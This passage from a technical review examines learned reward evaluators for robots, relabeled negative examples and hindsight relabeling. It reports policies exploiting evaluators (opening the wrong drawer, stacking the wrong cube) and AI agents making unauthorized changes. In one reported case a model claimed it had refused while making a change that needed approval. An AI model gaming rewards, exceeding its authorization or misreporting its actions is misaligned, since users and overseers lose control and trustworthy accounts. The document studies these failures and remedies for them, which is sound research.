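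| The same, plus relabeled negatives and cut videos | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.806 |

Leaving out all the synthetic negatives raised the overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than with no training. Without them, every demonstration in the training set had the top grade, so the model could learn to give a 5 to any video that resembled a demonstration and then be badly wrong on the relabeled and cut videos in the test. The large increase therefore mostly shows that an evaluator needs to train on the kind of negative that appears in the test.

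The relabeled negatives made no visible difference on RoboArena's real rollouts. All three trained versions had errors between 0.797 and 0.813, well below the base model's 0.929. The second and third rows of the table differ only in the relabeled negatives, so comparing them shows what relabeling adds to a training set that already contains genuine failures. The error was 0.016 higher with the relabeled negatives, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no effect.

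Lee and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion. RoboArena covers a single robot platform, and they argue that an evaluator for many robots needs failures from many robots, which relabeling and cutting can supply. That is plausible, but their benchmark has no genuine failures from other platforms to test it. FailBench allows a test, at least of the finished 8B model, because it includes five sources of natural failures on real robots besides RoboArena. On RH20T, a large collection of steered attempts, RoboReward scored 0.63 and its base model 0.59. RoboReward scored lower than its base model on the other four.

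On Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, training also reduced the 8B model's error more on the demonstration subsets (0.234 below its base model) than on RoboArena (0.079 below).

The RoboArena column still doesn't settle whether relabeling helps. Every trained version learned from RoboArena's own rollouts, which make up 7,337 of the 45,072 examples in the full training set. These rollouts came from the same platform as the test and had the same kind of human score, so synthetic negatives may have had little to add. The relabeled negatives could also have reduced false successes but added false alarms, a trade-off that mean absolute error would hide. Finally, every version trained on relabeled negatives was also trained on genuine failures, so the experiment can't show how well relabeling works for a developer who has none.

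### RoboReward as a reward for a real robot

Lee and colleagues also used the 8B model to train a policy on a real robot arm. On each of two tasks, they compared the model with a person's verdicts and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model. They measured success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull a drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
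| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward must have distinguished good attempts from bad ones well enough to guide learning, and most of the bad ones were presumably genuine failures by a policy that rarely succeeded. This is better evidence of practical value than a score on relabeled videos. But Lee and colleagues did not train a policy with the versions that lacked synthetic negatives or with the untrained base model, so the improvement could come from the RoboArena failures, the synthetic negatives, the base model or some combination.

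Other robot experiments suggest that RoboReward doesn't reliably catch even robots acting on the wrong object, the genuine failure that most resembles a relabeled negative. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found that RoboReward often gave the top grade to a robot that picked up the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, training a drawer-opening policy against RoboReward-8B raised the policy's success rate by 5.9 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the policy opened the wrong drawer by 11.6 points.

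### Adding genuine failures to synthetic ones

The experiments with Robometer come closest to reversing Lee and colleagues' test. Robometer is trained partly on comparisons, where it picks which of two recordings better fulfils an instruction. Some comparisons pair a recording with one of a different task, which is in effect a relabeled negative. Others pair a normal recording with a rewound one, or a success with a failed attempt at the same task.

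Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one version to predict only progress, a second with comparisons but without the failed recordings, and a third with everything. They tested how well each version's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes no version had trained on. Agreement is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. The last column is the average difference between the scores of successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

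| Training | Agreement with the true ranking | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The increase from 0.31 to 0.54 is the best evidence in this group of experiments that synthetic negatives help with genuine failures. Without failed recordings, most of the comparisons must have come from swapped instructions and rewound videos. If there were no ties, the version with comparisons would have ordered about 77% of pairs correctly, up from about 66%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of swapping and rewinding, and part of the gain may come from learning by comparison rather than from the negatives.

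Adding failed recordings raised the share further, to about 82%, so the synthetic comparisons hadn't made genuine failures redundant. Part of that gain may have come from a larger and more varied training set rather than from the failures being genuine. By contrast, RoboReward showed no visible gain on real rollouts when Lee and colleagues added synthetic negatives to genuine failures.

The same paper tests failure detection on 100 real attempts, 70 of which failed. RoboReward-4B had an average F1 score of 0.74, and Robometer had 0.81. If F1 was calculated with failure as the positive class, an evaluator that always answered "failure" would score 0.82, with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1. The results therefore don't show that either model detects failures better than a constant answer would.

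### The comparison that is missing

I-FailSense did very well on relabeled negatives but no better than chance on genuine outcomes. RoboReward's retraining experiment suggests that relabeled negatives add little when an evaluator also trains on genuine failures from the same robot. Neither result settles whether relabeled negatives are a useful substitute when genuine failures are missing, which is when one would want to use them.

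| Experiment | What it compares | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense | Relabeled negatives with no training | Whether genuine failures would have taught more |
| RoboReward | Genuine failures with and without synthetic negatives | How relabeled negatives do alone |
| Robometer | Synthetic negatives with and without failed recordings | How much of the effect comes from relabeling |

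The missing experiment would train the same base model twice, on the same successes and the same number of negatives, using relabeled negatives in one version and genuine failures in the other. RoboArena could supply both kinds of negatives because it contains successes to relabel and failed attempts on the same platform. Adding versions trained on cut videos and on a mixture would take little extra work.

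The test should then use natural failures and successes from robots that neither version has seen. To keep a stricter evaluator from looking like a better one, researchers could set each version's cutoff so that it accepts 90% of a separate set of successes from those robots, and compare how many failures each rejects. With 500 successes and 500 failures, a five-point difference in balanced accuracy would be distinguishable from chance. FailBench already has more than 800 natural failures, but researchers would have to exclude the RoboArena rollouts if the evaluators train on that platform.

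## Training a policy against evaluators built from different failure data

The attempts in a fixed test set come from policies that never trained against the evaluator. When the evaluator supplies the reward, a policy can learn to repeat failures that the evaluator wrongly accepts, so an error too rare to matter on the test set can become the most common outcome.

### How a rare false success becomes common

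A policy's attempts vary, and a few failures will happen to get high scores from the evaluator. Training reinforces those failures just as it reinforces successes, so the next round of attempts contains more failures like them. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the evaluator.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy. *CriticHack* uses a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

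p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Here p₀(τ) is how often the initial policy produces trajectory τ, r(τ) is the evaluator's score for it, and β is the weight of the penalty. Training multiplies each trajectory's frequency by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller β means stronger training.

In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, fails obviously in 89% and fails convincingly in 1%. The evaluator gives these outcomes scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepts every success and rejects 89 of every 90 failures, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99. The formula gives the following results:

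| Strength of training (1/β) | Successes | Convincing failures | Obvious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| 10 | 57% | 42% | under 1% |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | about 0% |

A developer who stopped at a strength of 5 would be pleased with the success rate, although convincing failures had become 18 times as common.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues saw a case of this on a real robot that had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave that the top grade. After training against RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack that held the pot, and its success rate was still 20%. Training against Robometer instead raised the success rate to 70%.

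### Negatives from the policy's own attempts

Researchers met this problem when they first used classifiers as rewards. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) learned a reward from examples of the desired final state instead of full demonstrations. A classifier trained to separate those states from a fixed set of negatives can supply a reward, but the policy may reach states that resemble neither group but that the classifier still accepts. The method therefore keeps retraining the classifier with states from the policy's own attempts as negatives, so states it wrongly accepts soon become examples of failure.

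The drawback is that once the policy starts to succeed, its real successes are also added to the negatives. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) instead has a person label a few of the states the policy has reached. This reduces what the paper calls the classifier exploitation problem, and the person no longer has to think of every kind of negative in advance.

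General-purpose evaluators such as RoboReward and Robometer again rely on a fixed set of negatives, because their developers train them once and others then use them unchanged to reward policies on new tasks.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* shows that a rising success rate can hide the resulting damage. In its main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt is a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The simulator measures both drawers, so these labels don't depend on the evaluator.

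The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, on 512 fixed starting conditions.

| Source of the reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, as its makers use it for training | +5.7 | +11.1 |
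| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs trained against Robometer's success score raised both outcomes. Training against Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures by 9.2 points more than training against the simulator's measure did, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. The task and training method were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

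The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% for policies trained against Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

### Why the usual checks pass

Developers usually check that an evaluator scores successes above failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed the first check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time on the initial policy's attempts.

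But 352 of the 424 failures made little progress on either drawer and were easy to recognize. A random success outscored one of these 91.4% of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 53.9% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.85

The second check passed because successes and wrong-drawer failures both replaced low-scoring failures. At the start of training, the formula implies that the logarithm of an outcome's frequency changes at the rate

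(average score of that outcome) − (average score of all attempts)

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The rates were therefore +0.32 for successes and +0.29 for wrong-drawer failures, so both outcomes became more common, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

Stronger training can also reduce successes, as in the later rows of the invented example. This happened in a restricted version of the experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that determined its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

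*CriticHack* then used the rule to make predictions before training on a different task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube of almost the same red nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacks of the two cubes competed with each other. Robometer scored attempts higher when the cube came from one of the positions, whichever cube it was, so the paper predicted that training would favor the wrong cube only when it stood in that position. With the wrong cube there, the share of attempts that stacked it rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, it fell from 18% to zero.

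### The negatives behind Robometer

The wrong-drawer error looks like one that relabeled negatives should prevent, and Robometer's training included many of them. These negatives were comparisons between recordings of two different tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues drew half of the pairs from a single dataset and half from two datasets, and set the target progress for the mismatched recording to zero throughout. Robometer also trained on RoboReward's training set, including its model-written instructions.

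Its other negatives are rewound videos and recorded failures. The datasets that mix successes with failures contain about 140,000 recordings, nearly three quarters of them from simulators. They include real rollouts from RoboArena and simulated demonstrations repeated with random noise added to each action.

One experiment removed each kind of comparison in turn and tested how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes. This measures the effect of changed instructions separately, which the experiment that added comparisons in stages could not do.

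| Training comparisons | Agreement with the true ranking | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Without changed instructions | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Without better and worse attempts at the same task | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.48 | 0.15 |

If there were no ties, adding the changed instructions raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 78% to 82%. This is some of the best evidence that relabeled negatives help an evaluator judge real attempts, even when it also trains on recorded failures. Relabeled negatives made no visible difference to RoboReward on RoboArena, but that test used the same robot platform as RoboReward's training failures, whereas this test used new scenes and several robots. The result is harder to interpret because Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected the test failures on purpose, so some may be staged, and because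 RoboReward's relabeled examples apparently stayed in the training data throughout.

### Should relabeling have prevented the error?

Relabeling a successful video of a robot opening the upper drawer with the instruction "open the middle drawer" creates a negative that would look almost the same as a policy's own wrong-drawer failure. The main objection to relabeled negatives, that they never show a missed grasp or a dropped object, doesn't apply to this kind of failure.

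Robometer probably trained on very few pairs like that, because it drew its instructions at random. Its training used about 416,000 comparisons. Suppose a third of them changed the instruction, half of those stayed within one dataset, and one in a thousand of the remaining pairs showed the same action on two objects in the same scene. That would leave about 70 useful examples, spread over every kind of object. (The half is a published figure, and the other two fractions are guesses.)

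The instructions from RoboReward's dataset are closer to the original ones, but they have a different gap. Lee and colleagues require near misses to keep the original object, so "open the middle drawer" can't be a near miss for a video of the upper drawer. It could still appear among the lowest grades, but no step in the procedure is designed to produce it.

Robometer does give low scores for a wrong object when the difference is obvious. In the stacking task, its average score for stacking the wrong cube was 0.52 to 0.67 when that cube was nearly red, but 0.12 to 0.17 when it was blue. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a real robot to move a bowl, Robometer accepted 18 successful attempts and no failed ones, while RoboReward accepted 6 successful attempts and 45 failed ones, often ones where the robot had moved some other object.

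Robometer misses finer distinctions, such as which drawer is the middle one. *CriticHack* notes that vision-language models are known to be weak at such distinctions. If the underlying model barely represents the difference, a few more relabeled pairs might not be enough.

The recorded failures in Robometer's training data didn't prevent the error either. Real rollouts may contain few clear examples of it, since wrong destinations caused very few of the setbacks that Liang, Lin and colleagues counted. Relabeling could supply any number of such examples if someone has recorded successes with both objects. *CriticHack* recommends such training but doesn't retrain Robometer to test it.

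### Remedies that leave the evaluator unchanged

*CriticHack* tests only remedies that leave Robometer unchanged. The one that needs the fewest resources is a check before training. A developer runs the initial policy 120 to 512 times, labels the outcomes and scores the attempts. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they can replace, training will probably make them more common. This prediction was right in all nine of the paper's main simulated studies, and the paper made seven of the predictions before training. The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label.

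Training more gently doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved was worse. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, another drawer had moved by more than 1 mm, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25.

A more successful remedy changes the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place, then renders the images again. An opened upper drawer appears closed, so opening it earns no reward. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward increased successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's own measure.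 In the stacking task, the robot stopped stacking the wrong cube altogether.

This repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt. The repair also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the program sets the glass upright before the evaluator scores the attempt.

*CriticHack* also trained a small classifier for the drawer task on 384 attempts labeled by the simulator. Of these, 288 came from policies trained in earlier experiments, some of them against learned rewards. This resembles the 2018 and 2019 approach of using the policy's own attempts as negatives. Training another starting policy against the classifier raised its success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Training the same starting policy against Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer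 failures by 3.8 points. The classifier had the advantage of labeled examples from this exact task, but it can't be used for other tasks.

### Adapting Robometer with failures from four sources

Developers can also use a few recorded failures to adapt a general evaluator to their own task. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of such failures on five tasks with a real robot arm: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup into a box, and stacking cups.

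| Source | How the failures arise | Recordings per task | Who labels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | A person moves the arm through a failure, resets the objects and has the robot replay the motion | 5 | A person |
| Policy rollouts | π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, attempts the task | 20 | A person |
| Human video | A person fails on purpose, using their own hands | 20 | A person |
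| Reconstructed scene | A program alters a successful motion in a simulated copy of the real scene | 30 | The simulator |

Only the policy rollouts contain genuine failures. People staged the hand-guided and human-video failures, and the reconstructed scenes use rule-based corruption, similar to the perturbations used for AHA.

In the reconstructed scenes, the program first moves the object and shifts the recorded motion to match. It then picks one stage of the task and makes one of seven changes:

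- stop before the stage begins
- leave the gripper open
- bump into something
- move too little
- stop while carrying the object
- release the object too early
- aim to one side of the goal

Every recording gets a label from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For the simulated failures, the label is

p = 0.2k

where k counts the milestones that the robot reached in order: touching the object, grasping it securely, lifting or partly moving it, aligning or placing it, and completing the task. A robot that lifts the spoon but drops it on the way to the plate reaches three milestones and gets 0.6. The program runs each failure in two simulators and keeps it only if they agree on the label and the objects come to rest.

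Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then adapted a separate copy of Robometer with each source, using the same successful robot demonstrations each time. They tested the copies on 250 rollouts from two other policies. People had labeled these rollouts on the same scale.

With five recordings per task, every source improved Robometer's ranking of these rollouts. Hand-guided failures helped most, and human video helped more than policy rollouts. Merely adding the same examples to the prompt made almost no difference to GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model.

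More data didn't always help. Ten policy rollouts per task worked as well as five hand-guided recordings, but twenty left Robometer worse than without adaptation. Simulated failures also helped up to ten per task but did harm at 25 to 30. The number of training steps grew with the number of recordings, so the harm may come from training for too long rather than from the extra failures.

With five recordings per task, simulated images without textures were as useful as realistic ones for adapting Robometer. With ten recordings, the realistic images improved Robometer further, while the untextured ones made it worse than the unadapted version.

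### Training policies against the adapted evaluators

The more important test is whether these evaluators train better policies. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained π₀ on three of the tasks and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy. The average success rate was 40% with the unadapted Robometer and at least 60% with every adapted version. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, 73.3%, but the averages for failures that took less effort to collect were only somewhat lower.

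Most of the improvement came from pouring and stacking, because the unadapted Robometer already reached 80% on removing the lid. On stacking, training against the unadapted Robometer lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. In one test example, it gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any cup. In a failed pouring attempt that a person had rated 0.4, its score rose to 0.77 just because the cup moved.

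These results count against the view that only real rollouts can teach an evaluator about failure. Tian and colleagues may still be right that altered successes can't reproduce how a policy reacts to its own mistakes, but an evaluator apparently doesn't need examples of every such reaction to give a more useful reward. Nobody controls which failures rollouts contain, while a person or program creating negatives can include several kinds of failure even in a small set.

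However, the samples are small. Each average combines 60 trials, apparently with one training run per task, so 60% and 73.3% are 36 and 44 successes. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment can't reliably rank the four sources. The gap between the unadapted version's 24 successes and the best version's 44 is much harder to explain by chance in the trials, although another training run might have turned out differently.

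The experiment was also a mild test of whether a policy would exploit its evaluator, because the reward combined Robometer's progress score with a person's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded. A convincing failure could earn a high progress score but not the success bonus. In *CriticHack*, by contrast, Robometer's success score was the whole reward.

Scores on the 250 test rollouts only weakly predicted which evaluator would train the better policy. Across the 15 combinations of evaluator and task, the trained policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the evaluator's ranking quality (p = 0.139) and 0.24 with its ability to tell successes from failures (p = 0.391). The test did identify the one disastrous case, the unadapted Robometer on stacking. These correlations may understate how informative the test is, because Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had already used it to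 select the best version from each source, which left smaller differences to predict.

Instruction relabeling was not one of the four sources, but every version of Robometer in the study had trained on relabeled negatives, both in the original training and in each adaptation, which added more by pairing recordings of different tasks. The improvement therefore suggests that a few recordings from the task itself helped in a way that relabeling across a million recordings had not. It doesn't show that the failures were responsible, because each adapted version also trained on successful demonstrations from the same robot and scenes, and the comparison was only with the unadapted Robometer. Testing a version adapted only on those successes and on negatives made by changing their instructions would show whether the failures mattered, and it would need no new recordings.

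## What hindsight relabeling research implies about evaluator blind spots

Hindsight relabeling and relabeled negatives both keep the recording and change the instruction, so they may share weaknesses. Researchers have measured some of these in hindsight relabeling. When hindsight relabeling is applied to a language agent, a model has to find an instruction that the recording fulfils, so it must make the same judgment as an evaluator.

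### Relabeling a language agent's run

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier of steel brackets for at most $2 each. The agent visits three suppliers' websites, compares their prices and delivery times correctly, and recommends the cheapest, at $2.40. The run misses the price cap, so it fails. Relabeling it takes four steps:

1. Classify the failure and decide whether the run is worth keeping. This agent missed one requirement but collected correct information. A run that crashed on the first page would have nothing to offer.
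2. List what the agent achieved, using only evidence in the recording. Here it found three prices and three delivery times, and identified the cheapest supplier.
3. Write a new request that those achievements fulfil, such as "Compare these three suppliers of steel brackets and recommend the cheapest", and check every part of it against the recording.
4. Store the recording with the new request as a successful example for training the agent.

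In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further with Hindsight Supervised Learning, a method that looks for every goal an agent achieved, even in runs that also fulfilled the original instruction. In one of their examples, an agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but puts a mug in the fridge instead. A large language model reads the finished run step by step, tracks the agent's location and what it is holding, and lists the goals achieved. For household tasks, it chooses from six templates, such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]". For each goal, the part of the run up to the step that completed it then becomes a demonstration of that goal.

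Such a run may contain many steps that did nothing for the new goal, because the agent was pursuing a different one. The model therefore labels each action as relevant or irrelevant, and training ignores the irrelevant ones. The method also draws some demonstrations more often than others, with the weight

w = (n/T)^0.8 × n

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the number of all actions. A run with 8 relevant actions out of 10 gets a weight of about 6.7, while one with 8 out of 32 gets 2.6. A run that needed only two actions and wasted none gets 2. Training therefore favors runs that completed a long task with little waste.

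The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator. Each version trained on the same 800 correct demonstrations.

| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| Plus relabeled runs | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| The same, but copying irrelevant actions too | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| The same, but with equal weights | 82.1% | 80.0% |
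| Relabeling only the last goal of failed runs | 79.3% | 67.9% |

With all 3,200-plus demonstrations, relabeling raised success in new rooms from 75.9% to 96.3%, averaged over three training runs. The gain was much smaller on WebShop, a simulated store where each attempt can achieve only one goal. The average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100.

Relabeling also works on robots. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, a real robot arm learned to put a green container in a bowl. Its success rate rose from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same training without relabeling. In a separate simulated task, shuffling the new instructions among the recordings lowered success from 94% to zero, so the method depends on instructions that match what the robot did.

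All of these results measure how well an agent performs after training. None of the experiments trained an evaluator on the relabeled runs, so their implications for evaluators are mostly inference.

### Side effects and wasted steps

A relabeler describes what an agent achieved, which can easily leave out harm the agent caused. The prompt in *Learning from Hindsight* has a model identify which objects the gripper touched, where they went and how the scene looked at the end, then write a single instruction of under 20 words. If a robot puts a mug in the microwave and tips over a glass on the way, the obvious instruction is "put the mug in the microwave". An evaluator trained on that run and instruction as a success would learn to accept the tipped glass. This is an inference, but experiments have measured how often agents do something unwanted in runs that reach their goal.

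*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made a change that the user had not authorized. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should have asked before acting. Those tasks have no required end state, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. Without them the share is 4.1%, which is the better estimate of how often a run that looks successful contains an unauthorized change.

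A relabeler that lists everything the agent achieved could turn a side effect into part of the request. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. If the relabeled request is "reply to the customer and update the ticket", the comment is no longer unauthorized.

The harm from wasted steps has been measured, at least for agents. In the ALFWorld experiment, an agent that copied irrelevant actions gained almost nothing from relabeling. Ignoring those actions during training solved the problem, but it would not teach an evaluator that any of them were wrong. If an agent deletes a file while looking for another, training that ignores the deletion neither encourages nor penalizes it.

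Relabeled negatives share this weakness, because the recorded actions usually fail the new instruction for a reason unrelated to any side effects.

The best remedy is an explicit check for unwanted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines the unauthorized changes as

W \ A

which is the set of changes the agent made (W) minus the set it was allowed to make (A). If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the series, the result is {cancel the series}. A program can compute this without a language model's judgment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares the whole final database with the expected one, so it also rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

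Without such a check, a test can easily miss the damage. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) points out that its tests confirm only that the requested state exists. In one task, the agent only had to read an access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one.

The agent's account can't replace the check either. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared databases before and after each run and found that one family of models made a change that needed approval while stating that it had refused. A relabeler that relied on that statement would list the refusal as something the agent achieved.

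Relabeling complicates these checks because A, the set of authorized changes, depends on the request. A developer should first compare the recorded changes with the original request, since a relabeler that sees the recording while writing A may authorize every change it shows. The developer should then check the changes against the new request, because a narrower request can make a recorded change unwanted.

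### Mistakes the evaluator copies

To write a correct new instruction, a relabeler has to know what counts as fulfilling it. Training an evaluator on relabeled data to gain that knowledge is therefore circular. The evaluator can learn to judge faster and more cheaply than the relabeler. It may also average out random mistakes in the labels, but it cannot discover mistakes that the relabeler makes consistently.

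Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled demonstrations by hand to measure how often this kind of mistake occurs, and found 180 correct. In one of the incorrect ones, an agent picked up a tomato and cooled it with the fridge, but never put it inside. The relabeler still recorded the goal "put a cool tomato in fridge" as achieved. Treating partial completion as success is also the most common mistake that judges of computer-use agents make.

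An evaluator trained on labels that wrongly mark unfinished work as complete would probably learn to accept such work, though nobody has tested this. These labels teach the evaluator the error it is supposed to catch, whereas in an agent's training data, a wrong label produces one flawed demonstration among many good ones.

Relabeled negatives have the same circularity, but a mislabeled negative encourages false alarms, whereas a mistaken hindsight label encourages false successes. Relabeled negatives can also depend much less on a judge. Hindsight relabeling needs an instruction that matches the recording, and few do. A randomly drawn instruction almost never matches, so a developer can skip the judge and accept a few errors. The dependence on a judge returns when a model writes near-miss instructions, as in Lee and colleagues' procedure.

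One good reply to the charge of circularity is that relabeling is easier than acting. The model that Li and colleagues used as relabeler got 90% of its labels right, but when it had to act, it solved only 34% of the household tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. Relabeling is easier because the model can read what each action did instead of having to predict it.

However, this doesn't show that relabeling is easier than evaluating. A relabeler can choose which achievement to report and leave out unclear ones, while an evaluator has to judge whether the instruction it receives was carried out, including any requirement that the recording barely shows. The 90% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how accurate the relabeler would be as an evaluator.

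Letting the model abstain also helps. In *Learning from Hindsight*, the model can discard a recording or leave an outcome undecided, and removing either option reduced the benefit of relabeling. When the model couldn't discard recordings, those of idle robots became false examples of success. But the same model writes the instruction and judges success, so it may make the same mistake twice.

A second judge built on a different model is a stronger safeguard. Suppose a relabeler produces 1,000 pairs, 100 of them wrong, and each judge below rejects 5% of the correct pairs. The judges' figures are invented.

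| Second judge | Wrong pairs rejected | Wrong pairs left | Correct pairs left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Tends to make the same mistakes | 10 | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| Makes mostly different mistakes | 70 | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

The benefit of using several judges depends more on how different their mistakes are than on how many judges there are. Even different models do not make fully independent mistakes, since *OSReward* found that strong judges tend to fail on the same difficult attempts.

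Reading the result from the environment removes the circularity. In PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, the environment returns text that names the item the agent made, so Li and colleagues did not need a model to infer it. Developers can do the same wherever a file, database or simulator records the outcome, but they may not need a trained evaluator there at all.

### When luck looks like competence

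An agent can take a bad risk and still succeed. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) shows how hindsight relabeling hides such risks. In its simplest example, a robot can take a long, safe route to its goal or a short one through an area that has a 75% chance of stopping it for good. Suppose the robot tries each route 100 times, and relabeling replaces every goal with the place where the robot ended up.

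| Route | Attempts | Arrivals | True success rate | Success rate among runs relabeled "reach the goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and risky | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Long and safe | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 of 100 (100%) |

The 75 robots that got stuck have become successes at reaching the risky area, so they no longer count against the short route. Schramm and colleagues call this survivorship bias and derive its size. In simplified form, the chance of getting through, as it appears in the relabeled data, is

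P(through | goal) = P(through) × P(goal | through) / P(goal)

For the short route, this is 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1. The bias disappears if the same actions always lead to the same result, because then no run depends on luck.

Hindsight Experience Replay keeps the original goal for some runs, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If it does this for one in five of the 100 short-route runs, 20 runs stay labeled with the real goal, and 5 of those succeeded. The other 80 are relabeled with whatever they reached, which for 20 of them is the real goal. The short route then appears to succeed in 25 of 40 runs, or 62.5%, when its actual success rate is 25%.

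This distortion affects what agents learn. In simulation, relabeling taught the robot to take the short route and a car to run red lights. Schramm and colleagues corrected the bias by weighting each stored step to cancel the ratio in the formula. In a task where wind might blow a thrown ball off course, the correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same problem in agents that learn by imitating runs with good results. In their example, one action always pays 1, while a gamble sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. If the training data contain each of three available actions equally often, a third of the runs that paid 1 came from the gamble. An agent that imitates those runs will therefore gamble a third of the time, with an average result of

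(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

More data would not help, because the losing gambles would be missing no matter how many runs the agent imitated. Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of imitation reliably reaches a goal only if selecting the runs that reached it does not change how the environment appears to behave. To fix the problem, they group runs in which the agent acted alike and label each run with its group's average result. In the gambling task, this raised the best average payoff from about zero to the maximum of 1.

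It is an inference that this bias matters for evaluators that score progress during an attempt or judge how well the agent worked. An evaluator that learned progress only from runs in which the robot arrived would give a rising score to a robot entering the risky area, because every robot that entered it in the training data got through. An evaluator that judges only the final outcome should still accept a lucky arrival, because the robot did arrive.

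Relabeled negatives inherit the bias from the recordings, before anyone changes an instruction, because demonstrations that collectors kept for their success are survivors too.

The remedies of 2022 are hard to apply to such data. Averaging over similar runs works only if the dataset includes the unlucky ones, and weighting can't recover failures that nobody kept. Developers need to run the agent several times and keep every result. In Khurdi's tests of nine models on 20 business tasks, no model did damage in every run of any single task. In 5 of 32 attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead with a change that lacked the required approval, so a single attempt would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

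### Requests written to fit the recording

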